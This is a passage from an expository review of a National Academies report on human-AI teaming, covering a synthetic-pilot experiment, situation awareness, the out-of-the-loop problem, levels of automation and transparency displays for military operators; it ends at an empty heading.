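Thirty crews each flew five missions. In ten crews the pilot was synthetic, and in ten it was a novice like the other members. In the remaining ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, slow progress and time spent in a warning or alarm state. The researchers also scored the pilot separately, measured how efficiently the crew dealt with each target, rated its teamwork and counted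 certain kinds of message. Cooke and colleagues reported these averages:

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

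The synthetic crews' mission scores were slightly higher than the novice crews', but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The synthetic crews were less efficient at each target, and their mission scores declined from the first mission to the last. Crews with the expert pilot did best on every measure in the table. In the journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) also concluded that a synthetic agent might become a full teammate, but not until it worked better with the rest of the team.

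The comparison with novices somewhat favors the synthetic pilot. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crew, even when they sent it clear and timely messages. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but a real crew would have had to fly those missions with a pilot that didn't respond.

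The National Academies attribute the weak teamwork to the synthetic pilot's failure to anticipate what others needed. It could communicate in restricted language but did not volunteer information, so its teammates had to ask for it, which delayed their work on the target. In the committee's account, the human members gradually began to copy the synthetic pilot's behaviour, and coordination eventually broke down across the crew.

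The message counts partly support this account, since the synthetic crews exchanged fewer updates and had to repeat more requests. A related analysis by Demir and colleagues, *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming*, found that coordination was rigid in the synthetic crews and unstable in the novice crews. The expert's crews were in between, with reliable coordination that could still change when needed. But the synthetic crews matched the human novice crews on mission scores and teamwork ratings, so "broke down" is a strong description.

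The committee also wrote that a synthetic teammate in the same study had modelled good coordination and subtly coached its crew, but in the 2016 report the coach was the human experimenter. Cooke and her colleagues inferred that an expert synthetic pilot could have the same effect. That is plausible if people copy good habits as readily as bad ones, but their synthetic pilot did not demonstrate it.

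### Quandt's request for a theory of teams

Before the main experiment, the synthetic pilot completed 120 test runs with simple software agents in place of human teammates. It averaged 889 points, well above the human pilots' average of 767. With people in the crew, its average fell to 608, so the test runs were a poor predictor of its performance as a teammate.

The gap illustrates the committee's claim that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances. Ryan Quandt (2023), a researcher at Claremont Graduate University who reviewed the report for a human-factors conference, accepted this claim but thought the committee had not followed it through. If studying the members separately cannot explain a team's performance, researchers need a theory of what a team requires beyond ordinary interaction between a person and an AI system. Quandt found no such theory in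 the report.

The committee made interdependence essential to a team but never defined it precisely. The term may mean only that each member has a role that contributes to the goal. But Quandt pointed out that someone who sits at a workstation and follows instructions, unaware of the goal or of the other people working toward it, contributes without being part of a team. He argued that members must also share an intention, coordinate their actions and have some autonomy.

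Quandt's own requirement is that an AI teammate be aware of its task, aware that its partner is aware of the partner's task, aware that the partner knows this about it, and so on without end. Philosophers use this kind of shared awareness to explain how people act jointly. But rescue workers coordinate successfully with search dogs, which would almost certainly not meet the requirement. Either the dogs are not teammates or teams can work with less awareness than Quandt requires.

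Quandt's point about unpredictability is stronger. A team member who responds to new circumstances will sometimes do something that nobody planned, and the others have to decide whether it is a clever improvisation or a mistake. People make this judgement about each other all the time, but the committee discussed unpredictable AI behaviour mainly as a source of uncertainty for testers. Quandt thought that working as a team might itself create uncertainty that no test of the AI system alone would reveal.

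Quandt therefore called for a mathematical, behavioural and physical model of human-machine teams that would describe trade-offs between how well a team's structure fits together and how well the team performs. He did not supply equations or say which measurements would test them. The proposal follows the work of William Lawless, who has tried to develop a physics of interdependence. Lawless invited Quandt to write the review and commented on a draft.

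Quandt was a little unfair to the committee when he objected that it used "model" to mean a computational description, a theoretical account or a set of good practices, and that none of these captures teamwork itself. The National Academies admit that no existing work had produced a computational model of human-AI teams or measured which features of a team matter most. In Research Objective 2-4, they ask for models that predict how teams with different members and designs will perform in routine conditions and when something fails. Such a model would have to predict from the synthetic pilot's design that its score would drop once people joined the crew.

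## Situation awareness and levels of automation

The synthetic pilot's teammates had to ask for information that a good pilot would have volunteered. Until they got it, they lacked part of what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on. The 2022 report relies on this idea more than any other, because people can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they have situation awareness.

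### Three levels of awareness

The National Academies use a definition of situation awareness that Mica Endsley, the committee's chair, published in 1988. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future.

The crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992 shows how the levels of situation awareness differ. Endsley listed the cause as a possible error about the autopilot's mode. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of about 140 knots, that angle would have meant descending at only about 800 feet per minute. Level 1 meant seeing the number they had entered and the altimeter reading. Level 2 meant realising that they were descending four times as fast as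 planned, and level 3 meant foreseeing that they would reach the ground well short of the runway. A pilot who read the number correctly but took it for an angle would have level 1 awareness without level 2.

Endsley also developed the best-known way to measure awareness, the situation awareness global assessment technique. Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, blank the screens and ask about each level of awareness. They might ask a pilot for his altitude, whether he is above or below the planned path, and when he will reach the lowest safe height. They compare his answers with the simulator's record.

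This method tests what people know before the task's outcome is known, and it does not depend on how they rate their own awareness. Its main drawbacks are that it interrupts the work, relies on memory and may teach participants what to watch for.

The committee cited a 2021 review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. That is a lot of support, but the committee did not report how many studies found no such link.

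### How people fall out of the loop

Suppose a computer takes over finding and resolving conflicts between aircraft. The controller, who used to look for conflicts herself, now checks that the computer has found them. It usually has, so she checks less often and gives more attention to other work. The computer may also show her less than she used to see, perhaps only the instruction it sent and not the traffic pattern that led to it.

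Even while watching the screen, an air traffic controller thinks about the traffic differently when a computer chooses the instructions. To choose them herself, she had to work out where each aircraft was heading, but she can watch the computer choose without doing this. When it misses a conflict, she notices late and then has to work out what is happening, which leaves little time to predict the aircraft's paths and act. She may also be out of practice.

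The National Academies attribute the problem to lapses in monitoring (including too much trust), poor feedback from the machine, and lower engagement in the task. Earlier experiments had found its effects. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Wickens and Kessel showed that people who had no part in controlling a system reacted to failures more slowly and less accurately. Carmody and Gluckman found that people lost much of their understanding of complex tasks at higher levels of automation.

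Endsley and Esin Kiris connected these effects to awareness in a 1995 experiment. Students performed a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules, and kept more control in some conditions than in others. When the expert system failed and they had to make the decisions themselves, those with lower awareness took longer. In a later reanalysis that ranked the conditions, the amount of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure. Automation had no reliable effect on how hard the students felt they were working.

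Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause of the loss of awareness. They also found that people who kept more control lost less awareness, which suggested that designers could protect it by automating only part of a task.

Endsley and David Kaber tested this idea with a different control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). This time awareness tended to rise with automation (a correlation of 0.60), as did workload. Endsley has since explained that automation can produce such results by freeing people to take in more information, at least at first, but that the benefit disappears when they have other tasks. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) supports her explanation. It found that drivers who did other activities were less aware under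 automation than when driving manually.

Because people often automate a task so they can do something else, they normally use automation under the conditions that harm awareness. Better software does not remove this problem. The committee quoted Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to have the information they need to take over.

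Some well-known accidents fit this account. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados and colleagues attribute the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 partly to operators who could neither find the cause of the failure nor fix it. But accidents usually have several causes, including poor displays and gaps in training, so studying them cannot isolate the effect of automation as an experiment can.

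### A failed handover in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied what happens when automation misses a task and gives no warning. They trained 204 students to manage a simulated sector of airspace, which usually held about eight aircraft at once. Half the students had a tool that highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and had to judge for themselves whether each pair would come too close. The other half had a tool that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both tools missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

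For example, a student might be using the more automated tool when two aircraft approach the same point at 37,000 feet. The computer usually sends one to 38,000 feet and adds a line to the event log as soon as she accepts the second aircraft into her sector. This time it does nothing, and no alarm sounds because the alarm only goes off once the aircraft are too close.

She is busy accepting another aircraft at the edge of the map. Nobody has told her that a handover has begun, and the only sign of trouble is a missing line in the log. To take over, she must notice that both aircraft are still at 37,000 feet, realise that their paths converge, predict whether they will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, and click on both to separate them. The first three steps correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, and the fourth is an action. The handover fails if she completes these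 steps too late.

On average, students with the more automated tool took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In that time an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles, a third of the required separation. The two groups still resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts.

Griffiths and her colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because the experiment was long and measuring it would have required interruptions. Their result therefore fits the out-of-the-loop account but cannot confirm it. Students with the simpler tool also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to act on a suspicion.

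### The lumberjack effect

Designers need to know whether more automation helps people more while it works and harms their performance more when it fails. To study this, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the task or covered later stages.

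Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that the measure always rose with automation, −1 means that it always fell, and 0 means that there was no consistent relationship. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
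| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The benefit in routine work was clear, but the evidence for a loss of awareness was much weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant, and only five of the eleven studies found a loss. The researchers advised caution about this result.

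They also found that the effect was larger when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure averaged −0.90. They recommended that designers keep people involved in choosing actions if taking over from a failed system is a serious concern. The individual results show that only two of these experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey worked on both. The boundary is plausible because it fits the idea that people stay aware by making choices, but two experiments from the same group are a narrow basis for a design rule.

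The meta-analysis also casts doubt on whether a medium level of automation could give the benefits without the drawbacks, because each increase in automation seemed to bring more of both. The National Academies similarly concluded that intermediate levels left people with better situation awareness than full automation did, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Whether the trade-off applies to experts

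Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who works on the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, came to doubt these predictions after years of experiments in realistic control rooms. They called the experience a "road to disillusionment" in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected mainly that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four experiments gave little support to the predicted pattern. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no reliable effect.

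*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a test with licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. Eight crews worked through procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. The operators' situation awareness rose as the computer did more, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found neither the expected fall in workload nor worse performance when something failed.

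Wickens, Onnasch and two others replied that the experiment had not really tested their claim. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they made five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the computer that guided the crews through the procedures kept working.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were, so an operator could score well without knowing the current readings.
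- The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems rose with automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Endsley agreed with all of these objections except the one about the valve fault, which she considered typical of many real failures. She added that the crews answered the awareness questions only at the end, when they might already have worked out what was wrong. They also had no competing tasks, and they had probably learned to expect a valve fault because every scenario included one.

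The objections to the awareness measure make the study poor evidence for a rise in awareness, but they do not show that experts suffer the predicted loss. Wickens and his colleagues accepted that the question was still open for real work settings and called for more studies of this kind.

Endsley was more confident because of the accident record. She cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that 58 percent included poor awareness or an out-of-the-loop problem. These cases show that trained pilots can fall out of the loop. But a collection of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots caught the problem, so it can't show whether more automation makes such failures more likely.

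In a reply to fifteen commentaries, including Endsley's, Skraaning and Jamieson discussed how researchers simulate automation failures. They quoted Shayne Loft, who worked on the air traffic experiment described above. Loft admitted that participants in most studies, including his own, see a fixed number of failures at random times. In aviation and defence, he had seen experienced people learn when automation is likely to fail and prepare for it. None of the commentaries defended the usual way of simulating failures.

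The trade-off has reasonable support for students doing fairly simple tasks and uncertain support for experts doing complex ones. Air Force command staff are experts doing complex work, but unlike the nuclear crews, they would also have many competing tasks. The National Academies listed the lumberjack effect among general findings that may be relevant to human-AI teams. Their chapter on interaction gives one side's account of the evidence, because it draws on Endsley's work and does not mention the nuclear experiment, which had appeared two years earlier. The chapter reprints a 1996 diagram of Endsley's and a table from her 2017 article. The model in that article is also the basis for the report's framework figure.

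### On-the-loop control

Some military tasks are too fast for a person to approve each step. In cyber defence, for example, an AI system might have to block an attack before anyone could read a warning about it. The National Academies accept on-the-loop control for such work, so the person can step in only after an error.

The committee assumed that the operator's awareness would normally be low, since she would be attending to other things, and that she would need high awareness when something unusual happened. Research Objective 6-2 is to find ways to get her from low to high awareness. The National Academies observe that a clearer display of what the AI system is doing helps only once she looks at it. She therefore needs something to alert her to unusual events and to situations the system was not trained to handle. She then needs a quick way to understand the situation and what the system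 has already done.

This request is hard to meet. If the AI system produces the alert, the person depends on the same software to detect situations it can't handle. A separate monitor could produce the alert, but its designers would also have to anticipate what an unfamiliar situation looks like. Without a solution, on-the-loop control fails the NATO group's test of meaningful control, which requires the person to understand the situation and have enough time to intervene.

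The difficulty grows when one person oversees several AI systems at different levels of automation. That person has to remember which systems wait for approval and which act without it, and the systems may affect each other in unplanned ways. Research Objective 6-3 is to study how much effort this takes and how people could manage it.

### Moving tasks back and forth

Another approach is to give people the task back from time to time to keep them in practice. In adaptive automation, the software switches control automatically, which it might do on a timetable or in response to a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, or a physical sign such as a change in heart rate. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual work made people more engaged and helped them keep their skills.

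Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while how long people spent under automation mainly affected workload. A designer may therefore have to adjust both. For instance, a command post could use a computer for routine tracking during most of a shift to reduce an officer's workload, but have her choose every response so that she stays aware of the situation.

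Changes in the level of automation are hard to time. A tired or overloaded person is less fit to take over, so software might monitor fatigue and workload and adjust the work before a failure occurs. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether people's own reports of fatigue and workload could serve as a warning. For each point that a student's workload rose above her own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that she would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. Rising fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. However, an earlier study by the same group had found no effect of workload, and the new experiment did not replicate its findings on fatigue. Designers therefore do not yet have a dependable signal for such a system.

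A person can learn fixed roles once, but when roles change during a mission, both she and the AI system also have to keep track of who is doing each task. A controller who believes the computer is still separating aircraft when it has just returned the job to her is worse off than one who never had its help. In Research Objective 6-5, the committee asked what information each side needs to avoid such mistakes.

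### Playbook control

In Playbook control, a play is a prepared plan known to work for a particular goal, like a play in American football. It divides the job into smaller tasks and leaves some choices open. The person can make those choices in advance or let the system make them during the mission.

Suppose a commander calls a play for searching a valley with three drones. She sets the boundaries and forbids flights over a village, but leaves the routes and the division of the area to the software. If she is busy, she can accept the standard version of the play. If she knows the enemy has a radar on the eastern ridge, she can require the drones to approach from the west.

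According to the National Academies, Playbook reduced workload in experiments, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations that did not suit the available plays. People found the plays easy to understand, and in later work they used them to control several drones at once. Plays also give people and machines a common vocabulary. What a valley search involves is defined for both, so the commander can judge the result against what she asked for.

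These results do not settle the committee's worry that people who delegate so much may not notice when a play goes wrong. The committee also pointed out that nobody had yet combined Playbook with advanced AI, especially deep learning. A play is useful because its steps are known beforehand, but a system that learns may change how it carries them out. In Research Objective 6-7, the committee suggested using plays as a fixed reference so that people could see how a system's learned behaviour differs from the original plan.

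### Awareness in a team

The National Academies distinguish two kinds of awareness in teams, both from Endsley's work. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member knows what their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know.

Suppose a storm is approaching during a joint operation. The air operations officer needs to know which flights it will delay, and the army officer needs to know whether supply trucks can still use a mountain road. Both need to know when the storm will arrive. If they share the same arrival time but the army officer has no information about the road, the team has good shared awareness but poor team awareness. Giving everyone all the information would overload them, so the committee preferred displays built for each role, with filters that let one officer briefly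 see how the situation looks from another's position.

Teams in multi-domain operations may also form quickly for a single mission. Their members may work in different places, use different terms, hold different security clearances and know little about each other's jobs. An enemy could also feed false data into the network to mislead both the people and the AI systems. In Research Objective 4-2, the committee asked for ways to help people detect such attacks.

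An AI system that works as a teammate would need a model of the task, including the current goals and who is responsible for what, a model of the people it works with, and a model of itself. An AI planner might use these models to recognise that the logistics officer is now responsible for fuel, that she is too busy for a minor question, and that the terrain is unlike anything in its training data. The committee used "self-awareness" only for a system's ability to track its own performance and limits, and stated that the term does not imply consciousness.

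An AI system's model of itself would do most to prevent failed handovers, because these often begin when a system goes wrong and nobody notices. A planning system that detected unfamiliar terrain could warn the commander before it gave bad advice. The committee posed this as a research question and did not claim that AI systems could do it. It also asked whether an AI system would work better if it tracked the state of its human teammates, and how people would cope when it changed its behaviour in response. For example, if the system stops asking minor questions because an officer is busy, she may not know whether it has any.

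Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that current autonomous systems cannot develop shared awareness with people. They give three reasons: the systems have too few possible responses for the variety of situations they face, cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and lack anything like the pain or pleasure that lets a living thing sense how it is doing.

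Their argument is conceptual and depends on a demanding idea of shared awareness, in which all parties understand a situation the same way. The committee required agreement only on the information that team members need in common. An AI planner and an officer could agree on when a storm will arrive even if the planner felt nothing about it. AI's lack of causal reasoning is a more serious obstacle, because level 3 awareness requires predicting how events will unfold, and the committee also thought that AI systems would need causal models to do this.

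### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers question whether situation awareness explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. If an investigator says a crew missed something important because they had lost situation awareness, that only restates that they missed it. It doesn't explain why a reasonable crew would have seen things as they did. Dekker and Hollnagel also thought such labels were hard to prove wrong, since almost any error can count as a loss of awareness.

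Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance and use one to predict the other. Endsley has defended the concept on the same grounds. Her freeze-and-ask method supports this argument, because a pilot's answers can be right or wrong however well the flight goes.

The reply works only where someone has taken such a measurement. No one questioned the crew during the approach to Strasbourg, so any statement about their awareness is an inference from the crash. The same is true of Endsley's figure of 58 percent for aircraft accidents. Even the 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice or failing to respond when an automated aid gave no alert, as signs of lost awareness. Where it did so, the finding that automation reduces awareness partly repeats the finding that people make more errors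 when automation fails.

Neville Stanton and colleagues accepted the term but argued, in their 2006 account of distributed situation awareness, that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds some of the information and passes it on when another part needs it, so nobody has to have all of it. On this view, an investigator should focus more on how information moved between the crew and their instruments than on what was in one pilot's mind.

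Endsley objected in 2015 that a display or a checklist can contain information but cannot be aware of anything. Her definition of team awareness also shows why this difference matters. If the responsible officer has not read a warning on a screen, the system contains the information but the officer still can't act on it.

The committee's chapter on awareness follows Endsley's definitions and does not discuss either criticism. It also expects AI systems to develop their own awareness of the world, themselves and their teammates. Endsley's objection to Stanton is weaker for such a system than for a checklist, because the system would not only store information but also interpret it and make predictions. Some of the team's awareness would then belong to a machine, as Stanton's account allows, but the officer in charge would still need enough awareness to know when the machine was wrong.

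## Transparency and explanation

The 2022 committee blamed the out-of-the-loop problem partly on poor feedback from the machine and expected better displays to help. Following Endsley and two co-authors, it defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The committee dealt only with what the person overseeing the system needs to know, though other writers use the word for openness about an organisation, its data or its algorithms.

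### Real-time displays and later explanations

The National Academies divide transparency into two parts. With display transparency, the operator can see in real time what the AI system is doing. With explainability, she can learn, usually afterwards, what logic or factors led to an action or recommendation.

An air-defence officer, for example, might have fifteen seconds to decide whether to fire at a radar contact that an AI system has labelled a missile. The next day an engineer could rerun the system on the same data, changing one input at a time, and find that the label depended almost entirely on the contact's speed. The engineer could then improve the software, and the officer could learn to doubt the label when the contact might be a fast aircraft. But this would come too late for the original decision. During those fifteen seconds, the officer would need a display showing that the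 label was based almost entirely on speed and was uncertain.

The committee thought that people generally cannot absorb long explanations when they are very busy. Under time pressure, an explanation mainly improves a person's mental model of how the system works, which helps her awareness on later occasions. If she has an hour to compare courses of action, she can use both the display and the explanation.

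The two parts overlap more than the definitions suggest. The committee wanted displays to include the system's reasons, and it accepted that a system may explain a recommendation while making it. In practice, the two differ in how long the information takes to absorb. A short reason such as "Identified by speed only" fits on a display, but a record of every step in the calculation does not. Early expert systems such as MYCIN explained their conclusions by listing the chain of rules they had applied. Critics have called the extreme form of this approach a soliloquy, because it gives people all of the reasoning whether or not they want it.

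Researchers also disagree about when people should get this information. Endsley and others argue that real-time displays matter more for systems that learn, because what an operator learned in training may be out of date. Other researchers think that people in combat will be too busy to evaluate an AI system's performance, so they should learn about the system in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee leaned toward real-time displays for urgent decisions but left the general question open in Research Objective 5-3.

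### What an operator needs to know

The National Academies compiled a list of useful information from seven sources and arranged it by the three levels of situation awareness:

- For perception, the operator needs the system's goal, its current state and mode, its plan and progress, and the raw data it is using.
- For understanding, she needs its reasons, its abilities and limits, the ways it might go wrong, and its confidence in its assessments.
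- For projection, she needs to know what it will do next, what is likely to happen as a result, and whether it can handle the situations ahead.

Some of the sources also include the system's past reliability in what the operator needs to know. In a team, the operator also needs to know who is doing which task and how one member's work affects the others.

An AI system should express its confidence with more than a single number, because it can be uncertain about several things. Endsley and Jones distinguished four in 2012. If a system reports a missile launcher in a wood, the image may be blurred or old, the object may be a lorry, the launcher may move before a drone arrives, and the drone may fail to stop it even if everything else is right. An officer can ask for a newer image to reduce the first uncertainty, but she still won't know whether the drone will succeed.

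The list records what researchers have proposed, and three of its seven sources are works by committee members. Nobody had tested it as a whole. The committee found that experiments on transparency had displayed such different information that it was unclear which items were most valuable in real time. Research Objective 5-1 is to find out which items people need for different tasks, because displaying everything on the list could overwhelm them.

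### Chen's three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a simpler scheme at the Army Research Laboratory. They adapted Endsley's three levels of what a person knows about a situation to describe what an interface should show her about an intelligent agent (software or a robot that acts with some independence).

The table shows how the scheme applies to one recommendation. An AI planner advises the commander of a supply convoy to switch from the valley road to the hill road.

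| Level | Information about the agent | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | The convoy is at checkpoint 3 and must reach the base by 14:00. Take the hill road. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it has considered | The valley road is flooded. The hill road is longer, but its bridge can carry the trucks. |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the uncertainty | Expected arrival is 13:40, with an 85 percent chance of arriving by 14:00. Traffic in the hill village is unknown. |

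The commander has just heard over the radio that engineers have closed the bridge. The reasons at level 2 show her that the planner's route depends on that bridge, so she rejects it. She would not have seen the problem from the 85 percent at level 3, because the planner calculated that figure for an open bridge. A system's estimate of its own uncertainty includes only the sources of uncertainty that its designers anticipated or that appear in its data.

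In Endsley's account, people predict what will happen from what they perceive and understand. Chen and colleagues did not think transparency had to follow the same steps. They suggested that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That would give the convoy commander less to read, but it would also remove the line about the bridge. Leaving out the other information is risky whenever the person knows something the system does not, and such knowledge is one of the main reasons for having a person there.

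The committee held that transparency should reduce people's trust in an agent when it reveals that the agent is unreliable. It judged a display by whether people accept the agent's advice when the advice is right and reject it when it is wrong. It also counted directability, the operator's ability to influence what the agent does, as part of transparency.

### Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles

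*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the scheme in a simulated control station. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions such as searching an area. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

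*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's science group, reports that participants monitored the vehicles before each mission and received four messages, two of which were relevant to the task. They then compared the two plans on factors such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities.

Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays:

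- The basic display gave only the plan, for example that a certain boat should search a certain sector.
- Another display added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent each factor.
- The fullest display also marked uncertainty, with transparent wedges and icons and with statements such as one that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

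The fullest display therefore tested only part of Chen's level 3, because it added uncertainty without a separate forecast of each plan's outcome. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Effect of adding reasons | Further effect of adding uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use (accepting the agent's plan when it was right) | Up 11 points, to 87 percent | Up 2 points, to 89 percent (not a reliable difference) |
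| Correct rejection (refusing the agent's plan when it was wrong) | Up 12 points | Up 14 points |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |
| Response time | No increase | No increase |

Over eight missions, the fullest display would produce about 1.4 more correct decisions than the basic one. Information about uncertainty mostly helped people catch bad plans, and they accepted good plans at least as often as they did without it.

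Participants had good reason to read the display, because the agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions. A real planner that made one mistake in a hundred missions would give its users much less reason to keep reading. Participants also reported more trust when the display showed more information, but this was not necessarily an improvement, since the agent was equally unreliable with all three displays. The rates of correct use and correct rejection are better evidence that participants relied on the agent appropriately.

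### Whether transparency keeps people in the loop

The committee's claim that transparency helps with the out-of-the-loop problem relies mainly on Wickens and colleagues' 2022 review of 15 studies. The committee says the review found "significant support" for the benefit, but does not say how large the benefit was or how many of the studies found it. This evidence supports the claim that transparency helps, but not the stronger claim that a good display makes up for most of what people lose when they stop doing a task themselves.

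The committee also listed publications that supported particular benefits. It cited ten for better oversight and performance, ten for better-calibrated trust, and only four for better situation awareness, which people out of the loop are said to lack.

Mercado's participants stayed largely in the loop because they chose a plan in every mission. Participants in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, were closer to being out of the loop. They watched an autonomous agent follow a route with obstacles while also looking out for targets, and at intervals they answered questions about the agent's status. Their awareness was better when they could see the agent's reasons and predicted outcomes, but this benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. Because their job was to watch, the experiment did not test how well they would have taken over.

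According to the National Academies, Kunze and colleagues found in 2019 that information about uncertainty improved how people took over from an automated system but also increased their workload. This is more direct evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem, though it comes from one experiment.

Many of these tests also came from a small group of researchers. Chen was a co-author of at least three of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, so her model has had few independent tests. There is fairly good evidence that showing a system's reasons helps people judge a recommendation they have to act on, but much weaker evidence that a display keeps a passive supervisor ready to step in.

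Displays that depend on the system's own knowledge also cannot show some failures, since software cannot report an aircraft conflict it has not detected. In Research Objective 5-2, the committee asked how to show people that an AI system is near its limits when the system cannot detect this itself.

### When more information makes things worse

Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to increase workload because operators would have more to read. They thought designers could offset some of the increase by combining the information into simple graphics and having the computer calculate the chances of success. Most of the experiments the committee cited found no increase in the workload people reported, although performance can decline even when people don't feel busier.

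In two of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, additional information reduced some aspect of performance. In one of these two, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent suggested route changes. The basic message only recommended a change. A fuller version added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the fullest also gave the age of the report. The age seemed to make the situation more ambiguous for participants, and it did not raise the share of correct decisions. It might have been useful if they had known how quickly fog usually clears, but they had only the number and had to work this out themselves.

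People's opinions of a display are also an unreliable guide to its value. Stowers and colleagues found that participants performed better when an interface showed uncertainty, but considered it less usable. The evidence on trust is mixed. Bhaskara reports that trust in Mercado's experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two experiments in which adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

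How a system displays its confidence also affects how long people take to decide, as Endsley and Kiris found in 1994. A percentage, a coloured bar and a ranking may all convey the same estimate, but an officer with fifteen seconds to decide needs the one she can read fastest without misunderstanding it.

### Explanations that increase trust without improving decisions

The National Academies cite research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on automation, even when the explanations gave them no meaningful new information. The committee explains this with a model of trust by John Lee, one of its members, and Katrina See. People may trust an explanation because it makes them feel safe, because it sounds like something an expert would say, or because they have followed the reasoning. They can only test whether the reasoning is sound by following it, which is slow, and a typical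 user may not be able to understand an AI system's reasoning.

A planner that recommends a flight path in pilots' vocabulary may gain their trust even if its reasons are poor. Designers who measure only whether users trust the explanation would count this as a success. To detect the problem, they would also have to measure whether users accept good advice and reject bad advice, as Mercado and colleagues did.

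Explanations also encourage people to treat a machine as a person, especially if it has a voice or calls itself "I". The committee thought this could be good or bad, depending on the context. In Research Objective 5-8, it asked for methods to both encourage and discourage it, because a human-like manner can quickly convey how confident or expert a system is. That could help people if the manner matched the system's real ability, but would mislead them otherwise.

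The committee wanted explanations to suit the person receiving them. A convoy commander may want to know only about a bridge on the route, while a logistics officer asks about fuel. A system may also have to withhold part of its reasoning from someone without the right security clearance, and the committee found no research on how this affects people's decisions. It also suggested that people might explain their own decisions to the AI system. If the commander told an AI route planner that she had rejected a hill road because of its bridge, the planner could stop recommending routes over that bridge. The committee did not know whether this would be practical.

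### Systems whose behaviour changes

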